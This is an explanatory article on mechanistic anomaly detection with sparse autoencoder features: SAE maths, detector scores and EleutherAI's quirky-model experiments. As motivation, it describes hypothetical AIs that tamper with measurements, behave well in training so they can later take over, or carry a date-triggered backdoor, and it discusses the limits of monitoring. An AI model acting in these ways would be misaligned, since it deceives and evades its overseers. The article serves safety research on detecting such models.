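# Using sparse autoencoder features for mechanistic anomaly detection

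## The detection task, the autoencoder and the 2024 proposal

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is the AI safety problem of flagging inputs on which a neural network produces its output through different internal processes than it uses on a trusted set of inputs, where its behaviour is assumed to be normal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of AI alignment, posed the problem in 2022, and others have since studied it experimentally. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) comes from the neighbouring field of interpretability, where researchers use it to break a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into features that a person might be able to understand. In April 2024, three researchers suggested running an anomaly detector on the autoencoder's features instead of the network's activations to see whether it does better.

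### The task

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Erik Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels-Koch, 2024) defines a MAD task by a network, a distribution of trusted inputs and a distribution of untrusted inputs, which may include anomalies. The detector's builder gets the network, a sample of trusted inputs and sometimes some untrusted inputs, but never labels showing which untrusted inputs are anomalous. Without labels, the builder can't train an ordinary classifier and has to rely mostly on what normal behaviour looks like. This setup suits the failures safety researchers worry about, since they may have no example of a failure until it happens.

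One of the two central examples in the post is measurement tampering, where an AI makes observations look good when the underlying situation is bad. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives an example (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has but does not report). A diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Ordinarily, the diamond appears on camera because the real diamond is still there and reflects light. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames of video, the picture does not change, so nobody can detect the theft from the prediction. But the reason for the picture has changed, and a detector might pick that up if the model's internal representations reflect it.

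The other example is a model that performs well in training because doing so serves some further goal of its own, and that turns on its operators once it can take over. During the takeover attempt, part of the explanation for its output is that it expects to succeed, which was never part of the explanation during training.

Both examples depend on the hope that every bad output has an unusual reason behind it, which Jenner (2024) spells out in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*. Many harmless outputs will have unusual reasons too. Daniel Filan, who interviewed the ARC researcher Mark Xu about MAD for the AXRP podcast in 2023, doubted that bad outputs would always have unusual reasons in the takeover case, because a model that has always been waiting for its chance is, described coarsely enough, doing the same thing on the day it acts as on every day before.

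Whether a mechanism counts as anomalous therefore depends largely on how finely one describes it, and there is no accepted formal definition of "anomalous mechanism". Jenner and colleagues call finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. ARC acknowledged in 2022 that it did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation", and set out to build one from heuristic arguments, a formal kind of reasoning that makes a claim plausible without proving it. Experimenters work without a definition by training a model to have two modes of behaviour, designating one as normal, and testing whether a detector can distinguish the other from it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt names one kind of character ("Alice") and by a faulty rule when it names another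 ("Bob").

### Unusual mechanisms and unusual inputs

MAD differs from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data, whatever mechanism the model uses on them. A model can process an OOD input with its usual mechanism, or an in-distribution input with an unusual one.

If a network that has learned to add receives two numbers larger than any in its training data, an OOD detector should flag the input. But if the network still adds them with the same algorithm, a MAD detector should not flag it, as Xu explained to Filan.

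The opposite case, which the two of them also discussed, is a model with a hidden rule. Before every decision, the model checks whether the date is earlier than day 50. If it is, the model behaves well; otherwise it attacks. Training stops at day 40. A request that arrives on day 50 can look just like the thousands before it, so a filter that looks for strange requests has almost no evidence to use. Xu proposed asking for an argument that explains why the model never did harm in training. Any accurate argument has to include the step "the date check always came out true". On day 50 the check comes out false, so the argument no longer explains the model's behavior and the detector should raise an alarm.

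The same logic also flags harmless models. If every date in the training data fell before 2023, then a model deployed in 2024 also sees a change in a value that used to be constant, and Xu granted that a detector of this kind would flag too much. He was less worried about cases where new inputs keep coming from the same distribution as the trusted ones. A clean sample of a million inputs then keeps the false alarm rate to about one in a million, even if the detector flags everything it has not seen before. However, *MAD Agenda*, an undated research note, points out that a great many inputs in deployment will differ somewhat from the training data, and that a detector that flags them all is useless.

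The experiments with quirky models include this problem by design. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) fits a detector to Alice's easy questions only, then tests whether it can separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Both sets differ from the trusted data, so a detector that reacts only to difficulty will flag Alice's hard questions along with Bob's and fail to separate the two.

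Still, the detectors in use rely heavily on methods from OOD detection. Johnston and colleagues hypothesise that anomalous examples produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier compared with normal behaviour. They look for outliers among the numbers inside the network instead of among the inputs, so the choice of numbers matters a good deal. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's approach, warns that anomalousness may not be a linear function of a model's activations. The speaker proposes finding features of the activations that explain why the model performs well, such as the product of three activations, and looking for outliers among those. Nobody has an easy way to find such features. An SAE also provides features, and researchers already know how to train one, but its training does not take into account why the model performs well.

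### How a sparse autoencoder works

At any given layer, a network holds its current input as a vector *x* of *d* numbers, the raw activations. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites this vector as a much longer list *z* of *n* numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from the list. Each entry of *z* is a latent. In the top-k version the steps are

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

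$$x' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

and training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared error

$$L = \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 .$$

The encoder first subtracts a learned offset *b* from *x*. It then multiplies the result by the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which has one row per latent, to measure how strongly *x* points along each latent's direction. After applying a second offset, it uses TopK to keep the *k* largest values and set the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that latent's column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, sums the results and adds *b* to produce the reconstruction *x'*. What each latent stands for is not specified in advance.

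As a toy example, let *d* = 2, *n* = 4 and *k* = 1, with both offsets zero, and give the four latents the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) for both encoding and decoding. The encoder maps the activation vector (3, 3.5) to 3, 3.5, 4.6 and 0.3. TopK keeps only the 4.6, so one number and the identity of one latent now represent the original pair. The decoder returns 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68), with a small squared error of 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

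SAE designs vary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) omits the second offset from the top-k encoder. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps it but picks the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so one input can have more active latents than another. Older SAEs have no top-k rule, and their training loss instead includes a penalty on the size of *z*. Gao and colleagues moved away from this penalty partly because it also shrinks the latents that stay active.

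The usual reason for making *z* longer than *x* is the superposition hypothesis, which *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2024), builds on. Under this hypothesis, a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are almost at right angles, and the network uses these to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. An autoencoder would therefore need more than *d* latents to give each concept its own.

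Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists a top-k SAE with 262,000 latents that the research group EleutherAI trained on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The "64x" in its name is the ratio of latents to activation dimensions.

Few latents are active at once because any one stretch of text involves few of the concepts a model can represent. Templeton and colleagues found fewer than 300 active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), even in the largest SAE. Limiting the number of active latents also matters for training. Gao and colleagues point out that if *k* comes close to *d*, reconstruction becomes trivial, and the autoencoder can do it without learning any particular features. About 65% of the latents in the 34-million-latent SAE never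 fired over a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues changed the training method to prevent this and reduced the share to 7% in an SAE of 16 million latents.

Low reconstruction error does not make an SAE good, though. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide autoencoder with *k* = 1, which could place a latent at every point of the space and reconstruct perfectly without revealing any structure. Templeton and colleagues say they lack a gold-standard way to judge an SAE's quality and use the training loss as a proxy.

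### Scoring a detector

Anomaly detectors are much simpler to evaluate. A detector gives every input a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. The experimenter built the anomalies, so they know which inputs are anomalous and can check how well the scores separate those from normal inputs. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input.

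If three anomalies score 9, 6 and 3, and four normal inputs score 5, 4, 2 and 1, there are twelve pairs of one anomaly and one normal input. The anomalies scoring 9 and 6 are higher in all four of their pairs, and the one scoring 3 is higher in two, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.0. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score normal inputs higher than anomalies.

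AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no alarm threshold. This makes detectors easy to compare, but AUROC can overstate how useful they are when anomalies are rare. With an AUROC of 0.99 and a million normal inputs, about 10,000 normal inputs will, on average, score as more anomalous than an actual anomaly.

### The proposal

Before the 2024 post, ARC had argued that interpretability needs "downstream" tasks to show whether researchers are making progress, and that problems like detecting anomalies might serve best. In early April 2024, Jenner and colleagues applied this idea to sparse autoencoders in two places.

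The entry "SAEs for MAD" is the eighth in a list of twelve project ideas and is two sentences long. The three researchers find it plausible that SAEs, if they work well, would be useful for MAD as well as for interpretability. They would be excited to test "different possible approaches to using them", but do not pick one.

The more specific suggestion comes later in the post, in a passage on what MAD and interpretability could do for each other. Evaluating SAEs from an interpretability perspective is difficult, Jenner and colleagues write, whereas testing how useful a given SAE is for MAD seems straightforward. They define the test in a parenthesis: "how much does performance on a MAD benchmark improve" when one applies simple anomaly detection methods in the sparse basis, i.e. to the latents *z*. With AUROC as the benchmark score, and the same kind of detector on the raw activations as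 the baseline, this comes to

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{detector on } z) - \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{detector on } x).$$

The formula is more specific than the passage, since Jenner and colleagues do not single out a benchmark, detector or score for this purpose. In the same part of the post, they say that MAD benchmarks would not measure everything one wants from interpretability.

This raises two separate questions. The first is whether an SAE helps detection, which can be tested by comparing detectors with and without the SAE on the same model, trusted data and anomalies. The second is whether detection performance measures the SAE's quality. This is harder to establish because the gain also depends on the detector and the task. For example, an SAE might raise the score merely by putting the activations into a form that suits a particular detector.

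## How a detector is built on autoencoder features

Jenner and colleagues left the choice of detector open, so anyone running their test has to build one first. The builder picks a layer of the network and an SAE for that layer, runs the trusted inputs through both, and fits a scoring function to the resulting latents. The detector then runs each new input through the same network and SAE, scores its latents, and flags the input if the score is above some threshold. Jenner's Python library for MAD, *cupbearer*, has separate interfaces for tasks and detectors, so a researcher can try a new detector on the existing tasks.

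Little theory guides the choice of layer. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, a blog post on the quirky-model experiments, uses SAEs at layers 23 and 29 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. An anomaly that is obvious at one layer can be invisible at another. *Mad research update*, an earlier EleutherAI post, plots a quirky model's raw activations on questions about city populations. At layer 1 the activations form clusters unrelated to whether Alice or Bob is answering, while at layer 16 the two characters separate clearly along the direction of greatest variance.

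Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, recommend using held-out validation data to choose the layer. This is awkward in mechanistic anomaly detection because the builder has no labelled anomalies to validate on. The builder can instead average over layers, as Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) do for image classifiers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

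For language models, the designer also has to choose which tokens to use, because an SAE encodes one token at a time but the detector has to evaluate a whole prompt. Suresh and colleagues count every distinct latent that fires anywhere in the text in one experiment, and look only at the prompt's final token in another.

### Training data for the autoencoder

Charlie Steiner, in an online exchange with Jenner, objected that SAEs are bad for anomaly detection because they learn their latents from a dataset, so an SAE can have a latent for an anomaly only if that dataset included the anomaly. Suppose the model that monitors the diamond vault has an internal direction for "the diamond is a fake", which it uses only after a theft. If the SAE's training data contained no thefts, no latent will represent that direction. TopK still keeps *k* latents when a theft happens, so the encoder represents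 the theft with whichever ordinary latents point in roughly the right direction. Steiner wondered about learning the latents without a dataset, by sampling activations at random and estimating which ones the model processes as typical.

Jenner thought this point was important but suggested two ways to address it. One is to train the SAE on the untrusted data as well, then use the trusted data to learn which latents are normal. If the untrusted data includes thefts, the SAE may form a latent for them, and that latent will stand out because it never fires on trusted inputs.

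Jenner's suggestion only works if the builder has untrusted inputs before training the SAE. Johnston and colleagues call a detector "offline" if it has access to the unlabelled test data as well as the trusted data, and "online" if it has access to the trusted data alone. The suggestion doesn't help in the online case, which they compare to a high-stakes problem where one wants to catch bad behaviour the first time it arises.

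The anomalies also have to be common enough for the SAE to learn a latent for them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When all features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. In a further test, the same design recovered only 43% and three other designs recovered 7–9%, because the reconstruction objective favours the most frequent features. A handful of thefts among a million untrusted inputs would add almost nothing to the training loss, so an SAE could easily fail to learn a latent for them.

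Jenner's other suggestion applies even to an SAE trained only on normal data. Anomalous inputs may activate the same latents as normal inputs but in unusual combinations, which might be easier to find in the latents than in the raw activations. In the extreme version, a detector would look for circuits, meaning the ways latents influence one another, and flag inputs on which the usual circuits are not active. Someone replying in the same exchange found this somewhat plausible but was unsure how well it would work against anomalies designed by an adversary. Jenner was also unsure whether latents are the right units for detection, even if they help people explore a network.

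Johnston and colleagues did neither. They used top-k SAEs trained on the base model, before the fine-tuning that introduced Alice and Bob. Their detectors therefore work only to the extent that the base model's features can describe what fine-tuning added. Those features may describe it well enough, but *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that the reconstruction objective does not guarantee how latents behave outside the SAE's training distribution.

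An SAE can also lose information on familiar data. In the same work, a linear classifier on the original representation of a set of images reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.998, while the best combination of top-k latents reached 0.897. The two methods had different amounts of supervision, so the SAE does not account for the whole gap, but a detector that uses only the latents cannot recover information the encoder dropped.

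### Mahalanobis distance

Once the trusted inputs are in the form of latents, the builder needs a score for how unusual a new vector *z* is. The standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance. Let *m* be the mean of the trusted vectors and *S* their covariance matrix, which records how much each latent varies and how each pair of latents varies together. Then

$$d^2 = (z-m)^\top S^{-1}(z-m).$$

A deviation of a given size from the mean adds more to $d^2$ in directions where the trusted data vary less. The same formula works on any list of numbers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* applies it to the outputs of small probes, joined across the model's layers, and Johnston and colleagues apply it to the raw activations.

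The full Mahalanobis distance has a property that matters a lot for the 2024 proposal: it does not change under any invertible linear change of basis. Suppose someone replaces every vector *z* by $z' = Az + c$, where *A* is an invertible matrix. The mean becomes $m' = Am + c$ and the covariance becomes $ASA^\top$, so the new distance is

$$(z'-m')^\top (ASA^\top)^{-1}(z'-m') = (z-m)^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1} S^{-1} A^{-1} A\,(z-m) = d^2.$$

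Rotating, stretching or linearly mixing the coordinates doesn't change the scores of a full Mahalanobis detector, as long as the transformation is invertible. If an SAE did only this, running the detector on the latents instead of the raw activations would not improve detection.

So an SAE can help only through its nonlinearity (the TopK step), its extra dimensions, or a score that depends on the basis. The extra dimensions are of no use without the nonlinearity. The outputs of a purely linear encoder would still span only *d* dimensions even if there were 64 times as many of them, so the distance would not change (with a pseudo-inverse replacing the inverse, which no longer exists).

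Using a basis-dependent score means trusting that the SAE's latents are the right things to measure. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) argues more generally that whether a data point is anomalous depends on how the data is encoded as well as on probability. If a data point looks improbable in one encoding, there is always an equivalent encoding in which it does not.

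### Scores for many latents and few trusted inputs

In practice, builders have little choice but to use a basis-dependent score, because they can't estimate the full covariance matrix of a large SAE's latents. With 262,144 latents (64 times the 4,096 activation dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B), the matrix has about 34 billion distinct entries. A trusted set of 1,000 inputs varies in at most 999 directions, and the measured variance in all the others is zero, so *S* has no inverse. Raw activations have a milder version of the same problem. For one of their offline detectors, Johnston and colleagues had so few examples relative to the dimension that they first projected the activations onto the directions in which the trusted data varied.

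The diagonal Mahalanobis distance avoids this by treating the latents as uncorrelated:

$$d^2_{\text{diag}} = \sum_i \frac{(z_i - m_i)^2}{s_i^2},$$

where $s_i^2$ is the variance of latent *i* on the trusted data. It needs one variance per latent instead of one number per pair. But a latent that never fired on the trusted data has a variance of zero, so the builder has to put some small floor under the variances to avoid dividing by zero.

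An even simpler score is the unseen-latent count, the number of latents that are active on the new input but never fired on any trusted input. Johnston and colleagues call it the L0 distance. This name can be confusing because "L0" usually means the number of all active latents. That number is useless as a score for a single token in a top-k SAE, because it is almost always *k* even when different latents are active.

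Suppose an SAE has four latents. On the trusted data, their means are (2, 1, 0, 0) and their standard deviations are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so the last two never fired. The variance floor is 0.01, and the new input is (2.5, 0, 0, 1.2).

| Latent | Trusted mean | Variance used | New input | Contribution to diagonal $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
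| 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 144 |

The unseen-latent count is 1, and the diagonal distance is $d^2$ = 1 + 4 + 144 = 149. Latent 4, the unseen one, contributes the 144, so the two scores largely reflect the same thing here. That term also depends on the arbitrary choice of floor. It would be 14.4 with a floor of 0.1 and 1,440 with a floor of 0.001.

The scores differ on latents that are rare but not unseen. If a latent fired with value 1 on one trusted input in a thousand and fires with value 1 again on the new input, it adds nothing to the unseen-latent count but about 100 to the diagonal distance, with the same floor of 0.01. An unseen latent that is barely active, at 0.1, adds the same 1 to the count as any other unseen latent, but only 1 to the diagonal distance.

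Neither score detects the kind of anomaly in Jenner's second suggestion. For example, with two latents, half the trusted inputs might have activations (2, 0) and the other half (0, 2), so that exactly one latent is active each time. A new input with activations (2, 2) breaks this pattern. Both latents have fired before, so its unseen-latent count is 0. Each latent has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 on the trusted inputs, so the new input's diagonal distance is $d^2$ = 1 + 1 = 2. Every trusted input has the same count and distance.

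The full covariance matrix does record the pattern, since it includes a covariance of −1 between the two latents. It has no inverse here, but adding 0.1 to its diagonal fixes that:

$$S + 0.1\,I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With this matrix the new input scores 20 and every trusted input scores about 0.95.

Johnston and colleagues also tried an alternative to the diagonal form, a Mahalanobis distance along only the top principal components, which are the directions in which the trusted data vary most. It does even worse on this example. The top component runs from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and (2, 2) does not deviate from the mean along it, so (2, 2) would score 0, below the 1 that every trusted input scores.

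The same full-covariance detector on the raw activations also gives 20 and 0.95 if the two latents have unit-length decoder directions at right angles and the reconstruction is exact, so this example shouldn't count in favour of SAEs. The diagonal form discards correlations, which are where an SAE trained only on normal data was supposed to help.

### Reconstruction error as a signal

Another idea from the exchange with Steiner is that the detector could use the squared reconstruction error $\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2$ as its score, without scoring the latents. If an SAE lacks a latent for something important, it should reconstruct the activations badly. The toy SAE from the previous section reconstructs (3, 3.5) with an error of 0.18. For the opposite vector, (−3, −3.5), none of the four latents points in a useful direction, so the error is about 21.

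It isn't clear that sparsity matters here. One participant in the exchange pointed out that this score uses the latents only to reconstruct the activations, so an ordinary autoencoder with a short, dense code might do just as well and be easier to train. The reply was that the two kinds discard different information: an ordinary autoencoder loses whatever lies off some low-dimensional surface, while an SAE loses whatever a few latents cannot express. Which loss is more useful for detection depends on how the network generalises and on what counts as an anomaly. Jenner and colleagues had already noted in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that sparsity is important for interpretability but not necessarily for MAD.

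Reconstruction error was already a familiar anomaly signal for ordinary autoencoders. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) found that adding the Mahalanobis distance in the latent space often improved the detection of unfamiliar images. An abnormal input can still reconstruct well, as the pair (2, 2) above does if the SAE allows two active latents. SAEs also make errors on normal inputs, which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes as persistent and poorly understood, so reconstruction error reveals an anomaly only if it stands out from these errors.

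Suresh and colleagues tested how SAEs handle unfamiliar text. They trained a small language model, with 25 million parameters, on a corpus of simple stories that should contain no typos, and trained SAEs on its activations. Then they added typos. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more latents were active on average at layer 6. To combine this effect with reconstruction error, they define an "energy score":

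$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here *s* is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and $p_i$ is how often latent *i* fires on that data. A latent that fires half the time has a weight of 0, and one that fires 1% of the time has a weight of about 4.6. A latent that never fires has an infinite weight, so a builder who estimated $p_i$ from a small trusted set would need a floor on $p_i$ too.

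The average energy score rose from 527.9 on clean stories to 568.7 on stories with typos in half the words. It was 558.0 on modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare. With typos in 20% of words, the energy score separated altered from clean text with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for the Mahalanobis distance. With typos in 80% of words, the AUROCs were 0.999 and 0.982.

This is decent evidence that SAEs register unfamiliar text, but it provides little information about how reconstruction error performs alone, because the energy score combines two signals. Suresh and colleagues did not compare their SAEs with dense autoencoders, and they avoided top-k SAEs because they needed the number of active latents to vary freely. Typos are also unusual inputs regardless of which mechanism the model uses to process them.

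Their experiment on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusal training) is closer to MAD. All the inputs were jailbreak attempts on Llama 3.1 8B, and the task was to identify which had succeeded. A detector that used only the number of additional active latents classified about 68% of them correctly.

### Setting a threshold

A detector needs a threshold, which Suresh and colleagues set at the average energy score of the training data plus some number of standard deviations. In a test with typos in 80% of words, a threshold of two standard deviations flagged 99.8% of the altered samples and 2.3% of the clean ones. False alarms rose to 29.7% at half a standard deviation and fell to 0.2% at three, where the detector missed 11.4% of the altered samples. The best setting depends on the type and strength of the shift, which a MAD builder does not know in advance. With trusted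 data alone, the builder can choose a false alarm rate but cannot check whether anomalies will score above the threshold.

To control the false alarm rate, the builder has to hold back some trusted inputs from fitting and set the threshold on those. The unseen-latent count is zero by definition on every input used for fitting, so a threshold set on those inputs would flag any prompt that activates even one unseen latent, though a harmless new prompt may well activate several.

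Held-back inputs do not help if normal inputs change after deployment. In EleutherAI's city-population plots, the trusted data are questions about large cities, and the normal test questions are harder ones about small cities. At layer 16, the two groups separate along the direction of second-greatest variance, although Alice answers both. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it compares Bob's hard questions only with Alice's. If the trusted questions score around 5, Alice's hard questions around 50 and Bob's around 60, the AUROC can be a perfect 1.0 while a threshold of 10 flags every test question.

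## The direct test on quirky language models

EleutherAI ran the test that Jenner and colleagues suggested, as a small part of a larger study of anomaly detectors. It first reported the SAE results in its second blog update on MAD, and they appeared again in the April 2025 paper by Johnston and colleagues. Detectors on SAE latents did about as well as detectors on raw activations, but no better.

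### The experiment

The prompts are yes-or-no questions that mention a character. In the population dataset, for example, the question is whether the character thinks a given city has more than a given number of inhabitants. The Llama results cover ten datasets, five on arithmetic and five on other subjects, with a separately fine-tuned model for each dataset.

In the original version of these datasets, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained the name Bob. EleutherAI pointed out in its first update that a detector could get a perfect score using only the name in the prompt, while real triggers are likely to be subtler. So the researchers made up 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names and fine-tuned the models on all of them. They fitted the detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on the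 hardest quarter, using the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names.

This made the task harder. Johnston and colleagues found that on the language model Mistral 7B, the extra names lowered a raw-activation detector's score or left it unchanged on every dataset except modular addition. This supports their suspicion that detectors had been relying on the names in the original task.

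The new version does not rule this out completely. The model saw all 32 names in fine-tuning, so it may represent "this is one of the Bob-like names", and a detector could detect that instead of the faulty rule. The detectors at least do more than recognise wrong answers, because they also work on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the unseen-latent count averaged an AUROC of 0.747 on those questions and 0.715 where the two disagree.

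The SAE detectors apply two online scores, the diagonal Mahalanobis distance and the unseen-latent count, to the latents of the base-model SAEs at layers 23 and 29.

### The averages

Johnston and colleagues report these average AUROCs for online detectors on Llama:

| Features | Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 |
| Raw activations | Local outlier factor | 0.762 |
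| SAE latents | Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | 0.729 |
| SAE latents | Unseen-latent count | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow outputs | Mahalanobis distance | 0.737 |

The local outlier factor compares the density of trusted examples around a new point with the density around that point's nearest neighbours. A point in a much emptier region than its neighbours gets a high score. A normalizing flow is a trained, invertible function that maps a complicated distribution onto a simple one. Here it maps the base model's activations to numbers that should be independent, each with a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak).

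The SAE results are 0.012 and 0.004 lower than the raw Mahalanobis result. The 2024 proposal would use the same kind of detector on both sets of features, but here the raw-activation detector uses the full covariance matrix, which the SAE detectors can't. The paper doesn't report results for the diagonal distance on raw activations or the local outlier factor on latents, either of which would help separate the effect of the features from the effect of the score.

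The results also vary widely across datasets, and no dataset has an SAE score near the 0.74 average. On addition, the two SAE detectors scored 0.999 and 0.998 when averaged over their layers. On hemisphere, where the task is to say which hemisphere a city is in, both scored 0.498, no better than guessing.

The hemisphere result is almost no evidence about SAEs, because Llama never learned the quirk. On some datasets, the model began to overfit before it had learned to treat the two kinds of names differently. EleutherAI checked for this by measuring how much better each character's answers fit that character's own labels than the other character's, and taking the smaller of the two differences. A value below zero means at least one character does not behave as intended. Llama scored below zero on hemisphere, SciQ (science questions) and NLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

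Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded models that failed to become quirky, but their Llama averages match the mean over all ten datasets, including these three. Without these three datasets, the raw Mahalanobis detector averages 0.857, the local outlier factor 0.843, the SAE detectors 0.843 and 0.846, and the flow 0.856. The local outlier factor loses its lead, which came largely from SciQ. In that dataset, the answer is "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, an unintended shift that could mislead any detector.

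The SAE detectors still score about 0.01 below raw activations, and the sentiment dataset alone accounts for that gap. On that dataset, the raw detector scored 0.541 and the SAE detectors scored 0.432 and 0.454. None of these scores is high enough to be useful for detection, so the gap doesn't show that SAEs are slightly worse.

### Matching the layers

Scores on single datasets can overstate the benefit of SAE features, because each detector's score is averaged over a different set of layers. On addition, the SAE detectors score 0.999 and 0.998, which looks like a substantial gain over the 0.925 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. But the SAE averages cover only layers 23 and 29, while the raw average covers more layers, including earlier ones. If the difference between Alice and Bob is harder to detect at some of those other layers, they lower the raw average regardless of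 whether the SAE helps.

The normalizing flow offers a way around this, since EleutherAI also ran it at layers 23 and 29. The Mahalanobis distance on the flow's outputs performed indistinguishably from the same distance on raw activations at those layers, with very similar scores on each dataset. EleutherAI found this somewhat surprising, because the full Mahalanobis distance is invariant to invertible linear transformations, but a flow is nonlinear. The match means the flow can stand in for raw activations at the SAE's layers.

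The table gives the layer-averaged AUROCs from Johnston and colleagues for the seven datasets on which Llama learned the quirk.

| Dataset | Raw, more layers | Flow, layers 23 and 29 | SAE, diagonal distance | SAE, unseen-latent count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.925 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Subtraction | 0.907 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Multiplication | 0.936 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
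| Modular addition | 0.867 | 0.954 | 0.980 | 0.956 |
| Squaring | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.504 | 0.475 | 0.486 | 0.482 |
| Sentiment | 0.532 | 0.548 | 0.460 | 0.468 |

Averaged over the five arithmetic datasets, the diagonal distance on latents scores 0.08 higher than the raw detector but only about 0.004 higher than the flow. The unseen-latent count matches the flow. Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore comes from the choice of layers.

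Combining the scores from all layers into one also closes the gap, with the raw detector and both SAE detectors reaching 1.000 on addition. The averages in the first table use these combined scores, so the raw detector may benefit there from having more layers to draw on. The flow again gives the fairer comparison, and it scores 0.737, the same as the unseen-latent count.

The scores also leave little room for an SAE to improve detection. The combined raw detector already scores perfectly on four of the five arithmetic datasets. On the fifth, modular addition, raw activations score 0.964 and the flow 0.965, while the SAE detectors score 0.983 and 0.986. This slightly favours the SAE, but it is only one dataset.

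Population and sentiment are more informative, since Llama did learn those quirks and the raw detector left plenty of room for improvement, but the SAE did not improve on it. On sentiment, a detector using features from attribution patching found a signal that the SAE detectors missed. Attribution patching estimates how much a result would change if part of the network's internal activity were altered. This detector measures the effect on a small probe trained to predict the model's answers, and it scored 0.741 with the local outlier factor.

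### Why the detectors agree

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors' AUROCs across datasets and layers and found a correlation of 0.99 between those of the unseen-latent count and the raw Mahalanobis distance. They take this as a sign that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because it compares AUROCs, which does not show that the two detectors flag the same prompts. The Llama datasets also fall into two groups, one with AUROCs near 1.0 and one with AUROCs near 0.5, and any two detectors that succeed on the first group and fail on the second will correlate strongly. Even so, the raw Mahalanobis detector had a correlation of only 0.60 with an attribution-based one.

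What seems to matter is how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations are at a given layer. The researchers measure this by

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where the two $\mu$ are the average activation vectors for Alice-like and Bob-like test prompts, and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the test activations together. No detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ the main exception. EleutherAI found that Llama separated the two characters less than Mistral did, which would explain why detection was worse on Llama.

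In principle, an SAE could detect anomalies even when average activations barely differ, because a weak difference can push one latent past the TopK cutoff and raise the unseen-latent count. The population and sentiment results show no sign of this.

Someone building a detector can't use *S* to predict whether it will work, because computing *S* requires knowing which prompts are Bob's. EleutherAI tried the total variance of the model's outputs as a substitute that doesn't need these labels, but it was only modestly related to *S* (*R*² = 0.21).

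### What the experiment leaves open

This test covered only one language model, two layers and two ways of scoring latents. The model also turned out to be poorly suited to the test. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations averaged 0.867 per layer on the population task, so the anomalies were detectable and there was still some room to improve. Johnston and colleagues report no SAE results for Mistral.

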